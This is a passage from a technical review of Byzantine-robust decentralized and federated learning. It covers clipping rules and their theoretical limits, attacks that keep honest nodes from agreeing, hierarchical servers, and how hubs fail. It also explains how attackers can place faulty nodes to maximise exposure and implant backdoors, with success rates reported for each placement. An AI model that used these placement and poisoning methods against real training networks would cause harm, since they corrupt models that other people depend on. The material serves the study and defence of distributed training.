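for every set S that leaves out neighbours with a total weight of at most b. Any such set could be the honest neighbours. The error may therefore grow with the honest differences, but it must be zero when all honest neighbours hold the same model as the node itself.

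The clipping rule satisfies this definition with ρ = 2. Roughly speaking, the differences at or above the clipping length τ have a total weight of 2b. Faulty neighbours make up at most b of this, so the clipped honest neighbours have a weight between b and 2b. The faulty neighbours can add an error of at most bτ, and clipping adds another by removing the part of each honest difference beyond τ. Because the clipped honest neighbours have a weight of at least b, the two errors together are at most the weighted sum of the lengths of those neighbours' full differences. The neighbours' weight is also at most 2b, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives ρ = 2.

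No rule can achieve a ρ below 1. Clipping would reach 1 if the clipped honest neighbours had a weight of exactly b, but choosing a clipping length that ensures this requires knowing which neighbours are honest. Gaucher and colleagues leave open whether a practical rule can reach 1. A fixed clipping length does not satisfy the definition for any ρ, because a faulty neighbour can still push a node by that length after all the honest nodes agree.

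### What the network's shape allows

The effect of one exchange depends on the honest subgraph, which consists of the honest nodes and the links between them. Let μ be its algebraic connectivity and V the variance of the honest nodes' models. If 2ρb < μ and the step size η is at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian, Gaucher and colleagues' theorem gives two bounds:

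average squared distance from the old honest average ≤ (1 − η(μ − 2ρb)) V

squared shift of the honest average ≤ 2ρbη V

The first bound is smaller than V, so the honest nodes end up closer, on average, to the target value. For the clipping rule, ρ = 2 and the condition becomes 4b < μ.

Gaucher and colleagues also proved that, for any algorithm, a guarantee based only on b and μ must require 2b < μ. Their proof uses three groups of nodes of equal size. Each node is a neighbour of every other node in its group and of k nodes in each of the other two groups. One whole group is faulty, but the honest nodes don't know which. With edge weights of 1, b = k and μ = 2k, so this network is exactly at the limit, where 2b = μ.

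Suppose one of three groups of nodes, A, B and C, is faulty. Everyone in A holds x, B reports x and C reports y. If C is faulty, all the honest nodes already hold x, so any robust method must leave them there. A cannot tell whether B or C is faulty, so it must keep x in either case. Now suppose A holds x, B holds y, and C is faulty and reports x to A and y to B. Each honest group receives one report that matches its own value, so it must keep that value, and the two groups never get closer.

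The groups can be arbitrarily large. With 1,000 nodes in each and k = 1, every honest node has 1,000 honest neighbours and only one faulty one, yet no algorithm works. Adding honest neighbours within a group does not help when too few links join the groups.

For ten honest nodes with edge weights of 1, the table shows the largest number of faulty neighbours per honest node that each condition allows.

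| Links between the ten honest nodes | μ | Limit for any method (2b < μ) | Clipping rule (4b < μ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every possible link | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Two full groups of five, two links from each node to the other group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ring | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |

When every node is linked to every other, the general limit is the classical one-third bound: honest nodes must outnumber faulty ones by more than two to one. The clipping rule requires a ratio of more than four to one. In the ring, a single faulty neighbour has about five times the weight that the general limit allows. Multiplying every edge weight by the same number does not help, because it changes b and μ in the same proportion.

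Gaucher and colleagues' theorem shows that, for values of b and μ beyond the limit, there is some network on which every algorithm fails. A proof that uses only those two numbers therefore cannot guarantee robustness beyond the limit. They caution that the theorem does not rule out robustness in every such network. A proof based on some other property might cover particular networks with more faulty neighbours.

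An operator cannot calculate μ in advance, because it depends on which nodes turn out to be faulty. If they sit at important junctions, removing them may leave the honest nodes poorly connected. The operator can at least limit b. Under Metropolis–Hastings weights, the link between two neighbours with dᵢ and dⱼ links has a weight of 1 / (max(dᵢ, dⱼ) + 1). A faulty node can lie about how many links it has, but its weight at an honest node with nine neighbours can't exceed one tenth.

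Sparse networks also slow robust training. *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks*, by Li, Cao and Song, examines the early phase of training, before extra nodes speed it up in proportion to their number. For existing robust methods, the length of this phase grows as the inverse sixth power of the spectral gap, a measure of how fast the network mixes. The paper's method reduces this to the inverse square when few nodes are faulty. In a ring of ten nodes, where each node averages its own value with those of its two neighbours, the gap is about 0.13. Ignoring constants, this gives a factor of about 235,000 for the existing methods and 62 for the new one.

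### Agreement on a drifting value

Bias can build up over repeated exchanges because each one starts from an average that the faulty nodes have already shifted. The next table gives Gaucher and colleagues' upper limits on disagreement and squared bias under the clipping rule, for ten fully connected honest nodes, as multiples of the initial variance. Disagreement is the variance between honest nodes, and squared bias is the squared distance between their current average and their original one.

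| Exchanges | One faulty: disagreement | One faulty: squared bias | Two faulty: disagreement | Two faulty: squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 2.4 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 20 | almost 0 | 3.0 | 0.01 | 57 |
| Long run | 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 72 |

They also give a simpler, slightly looser bound for the long run:

squared bias ≤ 4δ / (γ(1 − δ)²) · V

Here δ = 2ρb/μ, and γ is μ divided by the largest eigenvalue of the honest subgraph's Laplacian. With two faulty nodes, δ = 0.8 and γ = 1, so the bound is 80 times the initial variance. The honest nodes could in theory agree on a value about nine standard deviations from their original average.

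These are worst-case limits, and the real drift may be much smaller. In the five-node example, 4b equals μ, so the theorem gives no finite limit. Yet the squared bias settled at only 0.38 times the initial variance, because the honest nodes agreed after two exchanges, leaving no differences for the faulty node to exploit. In training, however, every local step creates new differences between honest nodes. Gaucher and colleagues still conclude that several exchanges between training steps improve the final result, though this requires more communication.

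A filter can shift the honest nodes' average even without an attacker. Suppose one honest node rejects its neighbour's value as an outlier, but the neighbour still moves towards the node's value. Only the neighbour's value changes, so the average of the two shifts. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving every node the same fixed clipping length. Two honest neighbours then clip the difference between their values by the same amount, so their average stays the same.

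A faulty neighbour can still push a node by the full clipping length in every exchange. Dezhboro and colleagues therefore also drop links at random, and more often when a neighbour's messages look suspicious. If some faulty messages still get through, errors build up in each node's running estimate of the overall gradient, so one version of the method gradually reduces the weight of old estimates. On handwritten digits, this version was up to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than the trimmed mean under subtle attacks. The proofs assume that the honest nodes' average loss has a single valley, so they do not cover deep networks.

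### Other filters between peers

Clipping between peers began with ClippedGossip, which He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, introduced. Its guarantee uses the clipping length

τᵢ = √((1/b) Σ_{honest j} wᵢⱼ ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖²)

A node can compute this sum only if it knows which neighbours are honest, and *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) points out that nodes are assumed not to know this. In their experiments, He and colleagues use a different length, which their theory does not cover. When they tested averaging, ClippedGossip's error grew roughly in proportion to the weight of faulty links divided by the square of the spectral gap. The median and trimmed mean had large errors even when faulty links had little weight and the network was well connected.

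He and colleagues also showed that one badly placed faulty node can prevent honest nodes from computing their correct average. Suppose a single link joins two large, fully connected groups, A and B, and a faulty node has one link to each. Every node in A holds 0. In the first case, B also holds 0 and the faulty node imitates a link to a third group that holds 1, so the honest average is 0. In the second, B holds 1 and the imaginary group holds 0, so the honest average is 0.5. In both cases, A appears to have one link to a group of zeros and one to a group of ones. Its nodes cannot tell the cases apart, so they must get the average wrong in at least one, however large the groups are.

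Nearest-neighbour averaging discards models instead of clipping them. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) has each node drop the f models furthest from its own and average the rest. If the faulty node in the running example sends 100, every honest node drops it and reaches 1.05. If it sends 0.9, the honest nodes at 0.9 and 1.0 drop the honest 1.2 and move to 0.975, while the other two drop one of the two 0.9s and move to 1.05. The honest average falls from 1.05 to about 1.01.

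Farhadkhani and colleagues combine this rule with worker momentum and a broadcast protocol that stops a node from sending different values to different receivers. Messages may arrive late, so a node waits for only n − f − 1 of them before dropping f. The method needs a link between every pair of nodes. They prove that, with n ≥ 11f, each round of mixing reduces the disagreement by at least 1.2 per cent, and the number of gradients needed stays close to the best known for a trusted server. With more gradients, the method can tolerate almost n/5 faulty nodes. In tests with a fifth of the nodes faulty, its accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary training without faults.

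A node can also test its neighbours' models on its own data. UBAR, a rule from Guo et al., shortlists the models closest to the node's own, then keeps those that perform best on the node's training examples. He et al. object that such tests work only when all nodes draw their data from the same distribution. A node with only pictures of cats would give a low score to a good model from a node with only pictures of dogs.

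Older work in control theory examines which networks allow agreement when nodes know only their neighbours' values. Its standard method is W-MSR, which LeBlanc and colleagues analysed in 2013. Each node discards up to F of the highest received values above its own and up to F of the lowest below its own, then averages the rest with its own value. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) explains that nodes don't need to know the network's shape or which neighbours are faulty.

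Discarding outliers can prevent nodes from reaching agreement even in a network with many links. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion (2012)* gives an example with two fully connected groups, in which each node has exactly one neighbour in the other group. If one group holds 0 and the other holds 1, every node discards its only outside value as an outlier, so no node ever changes its value, even though none is faulty.

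LeBlanc and colleagues' condition, r-robustness, rules out such stalemates. *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of nodes, at least one group contains a node with r or more neighbours outside that group. If each honest node has up to F faulty neighbours, (2F + 1)-robustness is enough for agreement. A node with 2F + 1 outside neighbours has at least F + 1 honest ones, so at least one honest outside value survives when the node discards F values. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) reports that some 2F-robust networks fail to reach agreement.

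In a fully connected network of ten honest and three faulty nodes, the smaller of any two non-overlapping groups has at most six members. Each of those members has at least seven neighbours outside the group, so the network is 7-robust and W-MSR tolerates all three faulty nodes. The clipping rule's guarantee allows only two, but W-MSR has a weaker guarantee, which is that the honest nodes will eventually agree on some value between their lowest and highest starting values. That value may be far from their average. A ring of ten honest nodes also fails W-MSR's robustness condition if one faulty node links to all of them.

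The table compares what the proofs cover for ten honest nodes with every possible link.

| Method | Faulty nodes covered | What the proof promises |
|---|---|---|
| W-MSR | 3 | Agreement within the honest range |
| Clipping rule of robust gossip | 2 | Models closer to the honest average after one exchange |
| Nearest-neighbour averaging | 1, or 2 with more computation | Training that approaches a flat point of the honest loss |
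| ClippedGossip | 0 | The same, for at most one faulty node in 10,240 |

The last figure comes from Farhadkhani and colleagues' comparison of methods, and it reflects loose constants in a proof more than observed failures.

### Attacks that split the network

Attacks on peer networks can target agreement itself. In He and colleagues' Dissensus attack, faulty neighbours push each honest node away from its honest neighbours, in the direction

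aᵢ = Σ_{honest j} wᵢⱼ (θᵢ − θⱼ)

In the running example, the faulty node would send very low values to the nodes at 0.9 and 1.0 and very high ones to the nodes at 1.1 and 1.2. Under the clipping rule, one exchange gives 0.975, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.125. The average is still 1.05, but the gap between the highest and lowest values falls only from 0.3 to 0.15. It fell to 0.025 when the faulty node sent 100 to everyone.

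Dissensus maximises disagreement only after the next exchange. Gaucher and colleagues designed the Spectral Heterogeneity attack to keep nodes apart over many exchanges. Gossip quickly removes differences between close neighbours, but differences between two weakly connected halves of the network last much longer. The Fiedler vector, the eigenvector that belongs to μ, describes this slowest pattern. It gives each node a number, usually positive in one half and negative in the other. If eᵢ is node i's number, the attack pushes that node in the direction

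aᵢ = eᵢ Σ_{honest j} eⱼθⱼ

The two halves therefore move in opposite directions. To calculate the push exactly, the attacker has to know every honest model and all the links between honest nodes.

Gaucher and colleagues tested both attacks on handwritten digits with 26 honest nodes in two fully connected groups of 13. Each node had eight neighbours in the other group, so μ was 16. They varied the number of faulty neighbours per honest node from 1 to 11, although the general limit for this network is seven and the clipping rule's guarantee covers at most three. Spectral Heterogeneity damaged ClippedGossip, IOS and a version of nearest-neighbour averaging for sparse networks more than Dissensus or the small-shift attack of Baruch and colleagues did, but the clipping rule held up well.

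The digit tests are modest evidence because they used a single random seed and an easy task. The attack was carefully designed, though, because for every honest node the attacker searched for the size of push that distorted the result most. A rule that discards outliers would throw away a poorly tuned attack, making the rule look stronger than it is. Gaucher and colleagues also observed on CIFAR-10 that the two attacks on agreement could affect training loss without a matching effect on test accuracy, so an operator who watches only accuracy might miss them.

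### Pulling models from random peers

Changing neighbours at random stops a faulty node from occupying a fixed position in the network. In RPEL, short for Robust Pull-based Epidemic Learning, El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui (2025), in *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning*, have each node repeat these steps:

- It takes a training step on its own data, using worker momentum.
- It requests models from s peers chosen at random.
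- It combines those models with its own, using a robust rule.

Nodes pull models and never push them, so a faulty node can send its model only to peers that request it, not to everyone in every round.

The main danger is that a node will by chance pull too many faulty models in one round. If 10 of 100 nodes are faulty and each node pulls 15 models, it receives 1.5 faulty ones on average. But over 200 rounds the 90 honest nodes make 18,000 draws, and El Mrini and colleagues calculated that the worst draw is likely to contain seven faulty models. Counting the node's own model, 7 of 16 are then faulty, or 44 per cent. With more than ten faulty nodes, at least half the models in the worst case would be faulty, and robust rules would fail.

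If the share of faulty nodes stays the same, the number of peers each node needs to contact grows only with the logarithm of n, the number of nodes. Total messages therefore grow in proportion to n log n, compared with n² when every node contacts every other. With 100 nodes, a round takes 1,500 transfers if each node pulls 15 models, instead of 9,900.

The proven formula for s is conservative. For 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them faulty, and 200 rounds, it requires about 635 peers per node for 95 per cent confidence of success. In El Mrini and colleagues' simulation, which modelled the random draws but did not train any models, 30 peers were enough to keep an honest majority at every honest node. With the same probabilities, a run with 30 peers per node would still have about a 6 per cent chance of at least one faulty majority.

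El Mrini and colleagues also trained real models, with up to 20 per cent of nodes faulty. On handwritten digits, RPEL reached very high accuracy with 10 of 100 nodes faulty and with 6 of 30. On CIFAR-10, with 3 of 20 nodes faulty, it reached nearly 75 per cent accuracy under each of three attacks. In that test, pulling six models per round worked as well as contacting all 19 other nodes. With the same number of messages, RPEL was more robust than methods that keep a fixed random network, especially when each node had few neighbours.

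The convergence proof does not cover these tests. It requires a robust rule with a coefficient κ below one sixth, even before allowing for the randomness of the draws. When 7 of 16 models may be faulty, no rule can have a κ below 7 / (16 − 14) = 3.5. The minimum κ is also too high in the smaller digit test (1.5) and the CIFAR-10 test with six peers (3).

Random pulling limits how large an error gets, but not how far it spreads. If each of 100 nodes pulls 15 models per round, each model reaches an average of 15 others, so traces of an error can reach most of the network within two rounds. RPEL also assumes that all nodes share a clock and that any node can contact any other equally easily. Sensors that can reach only nearby devices cannot choose peers at random from the whole network, so they still depend on the layout of a fixed network.

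## How do failures spread from hubs?

A hub is a machine that many participants depend on, such as an aggregation server or a peer with far more links than most. It can fail by stopping, by becoming too slow for the traffic it carries, or by sending out a wrong model. A spare machine helps if the hub stops, but not if the hub has already sent a wrong model to every participant.

### One server

When the only server stops, participants keep the last model they received. They can go on training alone, but their copies drift apart. No wrong numbers spread, and a spare server can resume from the latest saved model.

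An overloaded server causes delays before it causes errors. Suppose 1,000 participants each send an update with a billion parameters, at two bytes per parameter. The server has to receive two terabytes, which takes about 27 minutes on a 10-gigabit link, and sending each participant the new model takes equally long. Participants cannot distinguish a slow server from one that has failed, and if they resend their updates, the queue grows.

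A wrong model spreads fastest, because every participant starts the next round from it. Robust aggregation does not protect against this, since it filters the updates participants send to the server, not the model the server sends back. Research on robust rules usually does not address the problem. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026), for example, assumes an honest server. Participants could test each new model on their own data and reject one that does much worse than the last, but this test would miss a small bias or a backdoor.

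### Regional servers

Hierarchical federated learning places regional servers between the participants and a central server. Each regional server combines its participants' updates and sends the result to the central server. *SHFL* (2024) presents this design as a solution to the bottleneck at a single server. With ten regional servers in the example above, each receives 200 gigabytes in under three minutes, and the central server receives ten averages in 16 seconds. If a regional server stops, only its participants drop out, although the model may then miss information found only in their data.

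A regional server that sends wrong numbers does more harm than a single participant that sends them. Suppose 100 honest participants are divided equally among ten regional servers, and the average update in every region is 1.05. If one regional server then reports 100, the central average becomes (9 × 1.05 + 100) / 10, or about 10.9. A single faulty participant that sent 100 directly to a central server would have moved the average only to 2.04. The faulty server controls 10 per cent of the input even though every participant is honest. Its share can be larger if the central server weights regions by the number of training examples they report. By reporting ten times its true number, it would get a weight of 100/190, or 53 per cent.

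A robust rule at the central server limits the damage, but it now has only ten inputs. The smallest possible κ, the upper bound a rule can guarantee on the ratio of squared error to honest variance, is 1/8 for one faulty input among ten, compared with 1/98 for one among 100. If participants are assigned to regions at random, regional averages have only about a tenth of the variance of individual updates, so the best possible guarantee is a squared error of about 0.0125 times the variance of individual updates. This is close to the 0.0102 for one faulty participant among 100. If each region has its own kind of data, the averages may vary as much as individual updates, and the figure rises to 0.125. Random assignment therefore limits the error a faulty server can cause, but it gives up the short distances between participants and servers that make regional servers attractive.

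The next table gives the smallest number of faults that can move the result without limit in this network of 100 participants.

| Design | Faulty participants | Faulty regional servers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average at both levels | 1 | 1 |
| Plain average in regions, median at the centre | 5, in different regions | 5 |
| Median at both levels | 25, five in each of five regions | 5 |
| One server that takes the median of all updates | 50 | |

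SHFL uses robust aggregation at both levels. As with bucketing, grouping halves the number of faulty participants needed to make the system fail, provided they are concentrated in the right groups. In every design, one fault in the central server is enough to make the system fail.

Regional servers also pass the central model down to participants. A faulty server can give its ten participants a wrong starting point, so they return misleading updates even though they train correctly. The central server then receives updates that look like those from a region with unusual data.

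*Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (Alqattan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 100 participants under 20 regional servers and a central server assumed to be secure. The system used plain averaging at every level. In some runs, one, five or ten regional servers reversed the sign of every parameter. The paper concludes that hierarchy makes training resilient to attacks on general accuracy, because repeated averaging dilutes outliers and lets the model recover.

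Sign reversal is a mild fault to test, however. If the honest servers hold nearly the same model θ, one faulty server among 20 turns the average into 0.9θ, and five turn it into 0.5θ. Shrinking every parameter by the same factor often leaves a network's predictions unchanged, and always does in some simple designs. With ten faulty servers, the average is close to zero and the model is lost until training rebuilds it. A faulty server could do more harm by sending a carefully chosen wrong model. The hierarchical systems also had more chances to recover, since their regional servers ran 40 or 120 rounds of averaging, compared with 20 rounds in the system without regional servers.

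Alqattan and colleagues found that backdoors exploited the network's hierarchy and were especially effective when the malicious participants were in places covered by two regional servers, where they could connect to both.

### Lost hubs and overloads

Network scientists studied the loss of hubs long before federated learning existed. Much of their work concerns scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few links and a few have very many. Such networks can arise when new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links.

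*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared a scale-free network with one whose links were placed at random, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. Removing 5 per cent of the scale-free network's nodes at random did not change the average shortest path between the remaining nodes, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. The scale-free network broke into small fragments after losing its most connected 18 per cent of nodes, while the random network held together until about 28 per cent were removed. A map of the internet with 6,209 nodes broke up after losing its most connected nodes, about 3 per cent of the total.

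Motter and Lai (2002), in *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks*, added traffic to the picture. In their model, every pair of nodes exchanges one unit along the shortest path, and a node's load L is the number of such paths through it. Its capacity is

C = (1 + α)L

where α is the spare capacity. When a node fails, traffic takes new paths, which may overload other nodes and make them fail too. In scale-free networks of about 5,000 nodes with α = 0.2, the loss of a single heavily loaded node cut off more than 3,000 others. The loss of a random node usually did little. Networks in which every node had three links suffered no such cascade even with α = 0.05.

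The findings about connectivity apply to gossip, because knowledge cannot travel between nodes with no path between them. But *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a review by Albert and Barabási, discusses robustness only in terms of network shape and leaves out what the nodes do, and in a learning network a node that loses its links still has its model.

Losing hubs is less serious than the fragmentation results suggest. In *Robustness of Decentralised Learning to Nodes and Data Disruption*, Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a scale-free network of 100 nodes and removed the most central ones partway through. The loss of accuracy was negligible in the largest surviving group and between 10 and 20 per cent for nodes left with no links. Accuracy remained high even when the lost nodes had held much more data than the others. Isolated nodes needed a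 small dataset of their own to retain what they had learned, and they did far worse if the hubs disappeared before training began. The experiments did not test hubs that stay connected and send wrong models.

Motter and Lai's overloads do not occur in ordinary gossip, because each node exchanges models only with its neighbours and has less traffic to handle when one of them stops. Overloads can spread between regional servers if participants whose server has stopped reconnect to the others. Suppose ten regional servers have ten participants each and can each handle 11. When one server stops, the other nine can handle only 99 of the 100 participants, so at least one is overloaded. If it fails too, the remaining eight can handle only 88, and soon none is left. If each server could handle 12, the network would survive the first loss provided participants spread out evenly, but not the second.

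A server can stop the cascade by turning away participants it cannot handle, but it then loses their updates. In *Cascade control and defense in complex networks*, Motter similarly found that deliberately removing parts of a network can greatly reduce a cascade's size.

Spare capacity does not help when one machine cannot work without another. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020) compares cascades caused by such dependencies with those caused by overload. Learning systems have many of these dependencies. In federated averaging, for example, a participant with ample capacity still cannot begin a round without the server's model.

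### Where faulty peers sit

In a peer network, a faulty node's influence depends on its position and on how much weight its neighbours give it. Consider a hub with 20 neighbours that have no other links. If each neighbour averages its own model equally with the hub's, the hub gets a weight of 1/2 from each, for a total of 10. Under Metropolis–Hastings weights, it gets only 1/21 from each, for a total of 0.95. No node's total can exceed 1 under these weights, so a hub affects many nodes at once but each of them only slightly.

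*The Impact of Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning Networks* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2023) compares where an attacker could place five faulty nodes in a network of 25. The nodes learned to sort small pictures of clothing into ten classes and gave their neighbours equal weight. The faulty ones trained on images altered to increase the model's error. In networks where nodes link only to others nearby, with similar data at every node, final accuracy was 19.6 per cent when the faulty nodes were spread out, 22.3 per cent when they were placed at random, and 34.8 per cent when they occupied the most central positions. Central nodes in such networks tend to be close together, so they influence many of the same neighbours. In networks with random links, the most damaging placement lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point more than the next most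 damaging.

*Adversarial Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (Piaseczny, Ruzomberka and colleagues, 2025) also tested networks with hubs. In the sparsest, placing faulty nodes centrally did the most harm, reducing final accuracy to 19.3 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for random placement. Random placement did the most harm at medium density, and spreading the faulty nodes out did the most in the densest networks. Central placement also became less effective in larger networks with more faulty nodes.

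The attacker's choice of position matters less if the network later changes. In networks of nearby nodes, a placement that combined distance with centrality reduced final accuracy to 21.9 per cent when 10 per cent of nodes and 2 per cent of links failed after the choice was made. Accuracy was 27.6 per cent when 30 per cent of nodes and 20 per cent of links failed.

The 2025 paper also gives a theoretical argument that eigenvector centrality, which is high for a node whose neighbours are themselves well connected, is a poor guide for an attacker. The argument assumes that all nodes have the same number of links. In a connected network like this, all nodes also have the same eigenvector centrality, so the argument cannot show whether central nodes are better or worse targets than others.

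Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, replaced general measures of centrality with a direct calculation of influence. Let W be the matrix of gossip weights, B the set of faulty nodes and H the set of honest ones. Over T rounds, the average honest node's exposure is

Φ = (1/|H|) Σₜ Σ_{i∈H} Σ_{k∈B} [Wᵗ]ᵢₖ, for t from 1 to T

Here [Wᵗ]ᵢₖ is the total weight that reaches node i from node k after t exchanges, along all paths. The attacker can find a harmful placement without training a model, by adding faulty nodes one at a time, each time choosing the node that increases Φ most, and then trying to swap them for others.

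The experiment tested the method on handwritten digits with 50 nodes, five of them faulty, for 30 rounds of plain gossip under Metropolis–Hastings weights. The faulty nodes all pushed in the same direction, by 64 times the initial length of their own models. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the honest nodes lost, averaged over five runs.

| Network | Random | Most links | Spread out | Highest exposure |
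|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of small, fully connected groups | 18.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 | 21.2 |
| Small groups with more links between them | 19.8 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 20.8 |
| Scale-free | 14.1 | 19.6 | 17.1 | 20.5 |
| Communities with uneven numbers of links | 16.1 | 20.6 | 16.5 | 21.3 |
| Dense core and sparse edge | 13.1 | 19.3 | 17.1 | 20.8 |
| Links only to nearby nodes | 15.2 | 15.3 | 18.4 | 20.6 |

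Targeting the nodes with the most links did more harm than spreading the targets out in networks where a few nodes had far more links than the rest, but less harm where links were local or evenly shared. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, especially in the second row. Accidental faults don't target particular positions, so the random column is the better guide to their effects. The results suggest that networks with hubs suffer less than others from accidents and more from attackers who know the layout.

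The position of the faulty nodes had a larger effect on backdoors, which fade as they pass through honest nodes. In the scale-free network, the backdoor worked on 19.7 per cent of test images when the faulty nodes were placed at random, 34.3 per cent when they were spread out, 49.6 per cent when they were the nodes with the most links and 59.5 per cent when they were the nodes with the highest exposure.

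Under plain gossip, a good position helps the attacker mainly in the early rounds. After many exchanges, every entry of Wᵗ approaches 1/n, so all placements then add the same exposure per round. With a robust rule, the difference can last longer. Gabrielli and Tolomei tested BALANCE, a rule in which a node ignores models too different from its own, on a network of 20 nodes, four of them faulty. In a 300-round attack on general accuracy, the gap between high-exposure positions and those used in BALANCE's original evaluation grew during training.

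The same change of positions raised the success rate of backdoors from 39.2 to 99.8 per cent in a network with random links, and from 16.0 to 82.4 per cent in a ring. BALANCE sometimes did worse than plain averaging. Its settings were loose, allowing a neighbour's model to differ from the node's own model by 1.5 times the length of the node's own model at the start of training and about 0.9 times at the end. The accepted neighbours shared three quarters of the total weight, so a neighbour that was the only one accepted had more influence than it would have had under plain averaging. Tests that fix the faulty nodes' positions arbitrarily can therefore make a defence look much stronger than it is.

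Gabrielli and Tolomei point out that a participant's position makes no difference in a network with a server, because an update that gets past the server's filter reaches every participant in the same round.

### Copies of the server

Participants can tolerate a faulty server by sending their updates to several servers and taking the median of the models they get back. If three honest servers send 1.05 and a faulty one sends 100, the median is 1.05. Each server also applies a robust rule to the updates it receives, which limits the effect of faulty participants.

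This protection depends on the honest servers holding nearly the same model. A faulty participant can send different updates to different servers, and a slow link can cause one server to miss updates that the others receive. These differences may grow from round to round, so the servers have to agree on which updates arrived or regularly bring their models back together. Without signatures, this requires fewer than one-third of the servers to be faulty, so tolerating one faulty server takes at least four servers in total.

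With 100 participants, using four servers instead of one requires 400 uploads and 400 downloads per round instead of 100 of each, plus the traffic between servers. Aggregation takes four times as much computation. Training, which usually takes the most computation, doesn't increase because each participant still computes one update.

The benefit depends on whether the servers fail independently. If each of the four has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong during a training run, and the faults are independent, the chance that two or more go wrong is about 0.06 per cent. Adding a 0.5 per cent chance of a fault that all four share, such as a software bug or a stolen administrator's password, raises the total to about 0.56 per cent, so four servers are less than twice as safe as one. Running different software under different administrators reduces the shared risk, but it costs more and makes small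 numerical differences between the servers harder to interpret. The servers may still all depend on the same initial model, list of participants and cloud provider.

A second server does not provide a backup if the system needs both to work. *DSFL* (Herath, Rahulamathavan and colleagues, 2025) uses two servers to keep updates private while filtering out faulty participants. It builds on an earlier design, LSFL, in which a participant with update x picks random noise ε and sends x + ε to one server and x − ε to the other. Neither server can read the update, but the noise cancels when they combine their totals. If either server stops, the other has only noisy updates. If each server is available 99 per cent of the time, both are available only about 98 per cent of the time. If either sends a wrong total, the combined model is also wrong. *DSFL* assumes that both servers follow the protocol,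 though they may try to read private data, so it does not address faulty servers.

They also found that LSFL's privacy fails if a single participant cooperates with one of the servers. For each participant, the second server sends the first the difference between half of that participant's x − ε and the overall average. If one participant reveals its x − ε to the first server, that server can work out the average, then everyone else's x − ε. It already holds every x + ε, so it can recover every update. DSFL replaces this scheme with one based on groups of participants. Herath and colleagues report that each round takes 55.9 milliseconds and uses 1,088 kilobytes, which is small enough for phones and sensors.

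### No server, or a trusted one

Removing the server eliminates the one machine whose failure would stop every node, but each node then has to judge its neighbours with less information. Peng Sun, Liu and colleagues warn in *Byzantine-robust Decentralized Federated Learning via Dual-domain Clustering and Trust Bootstrapping* that faulty nodes may make up most of an honest node's neighbours even when they are a minority of the network. Suppose 20 of 100 nodes are faulty and each honest node has four neighbours chosen at random. On average, about two of the 80 honest nodes will have three or four faulty neighbours, whereas a server that received all 100 updates would have 80 from honest nodes.

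In Sun and colleagues' remedy, each node uses its own model as a reference. The node compares its neighbours' models with one another and generates an artificial dataset from each model to estimate what kind of data produced it. It then sorts the models into two groups and averages the group more similar to its own model. The method is meant to work even when most of a node's neighbours are faulty. But every node must generate a dataset for itself and for each neighbour in every round, work that a server could do once for the whole network.

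Nodes in peer networks also share some dependencies. They usually start from the same model and run the same software, and they need some way to find one another. If a single directory service provides their addresses, that service is a hub even though it never handles a model.

A trusted server can compare all updates and track each participant's behaviour over time. It can also test updates on its own data, which allows it to tolerate a faulty majority. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes a server that scores every update by its error on a reference task and uses only the best ones. The method needs only one honest participant per round, and the faulty participants may change between rounds. A rule that only compares updates with one another cannot tolerate a faulty majority, because that majority can look exactly like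 an honest one. As with FLTrust, the server's reference data must be representative, and secure aggregation would rule out this kind of scoring.

A company that trains on its own machines already has to trust its staff and software, so it may be safer with a well-protected server and a tested backup than with many peers that each filter what they receive using partial information. Volunteers who do not know one another may have no operator they all trust, but the open training runs described later still rely on hubs, such as validators and shared storage.

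## What happens when the model is split across machines?

Some networks give each machine only part of a large language model, because the whole model may not fit on one volunteer's graphics card. The machines then depend on one another's intermediate results, so one machine's error can make honest machines look faulty.

### Pipelines and swarms

In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds a group of layers, called a stage. In the forward pass, the first machine processes a small batch of examples and sends its outputs, called activations, to the next machine, and so on until the last machine calculates the loss. In the backward pass, each machine sends the previous one an activation gradient, which measures how the loss would change if the previous machine's activations changed slightly. Each machine also uses the same information to compute a weight gradient for its own parameters. Several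 machines usually hold the same stage, process different batches and average their weight gradients.

*SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) explains why splitting a model across machines can work over slow connections. In a simplified case where each stage multiplies n × n matrices, computation grows with n³ and communication with n². Doubling n multiplies the computation by eight but the data sent by only four, so training larger models involves relatively less waiting for the network. According to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), decentralised training with pipelines is now well established.

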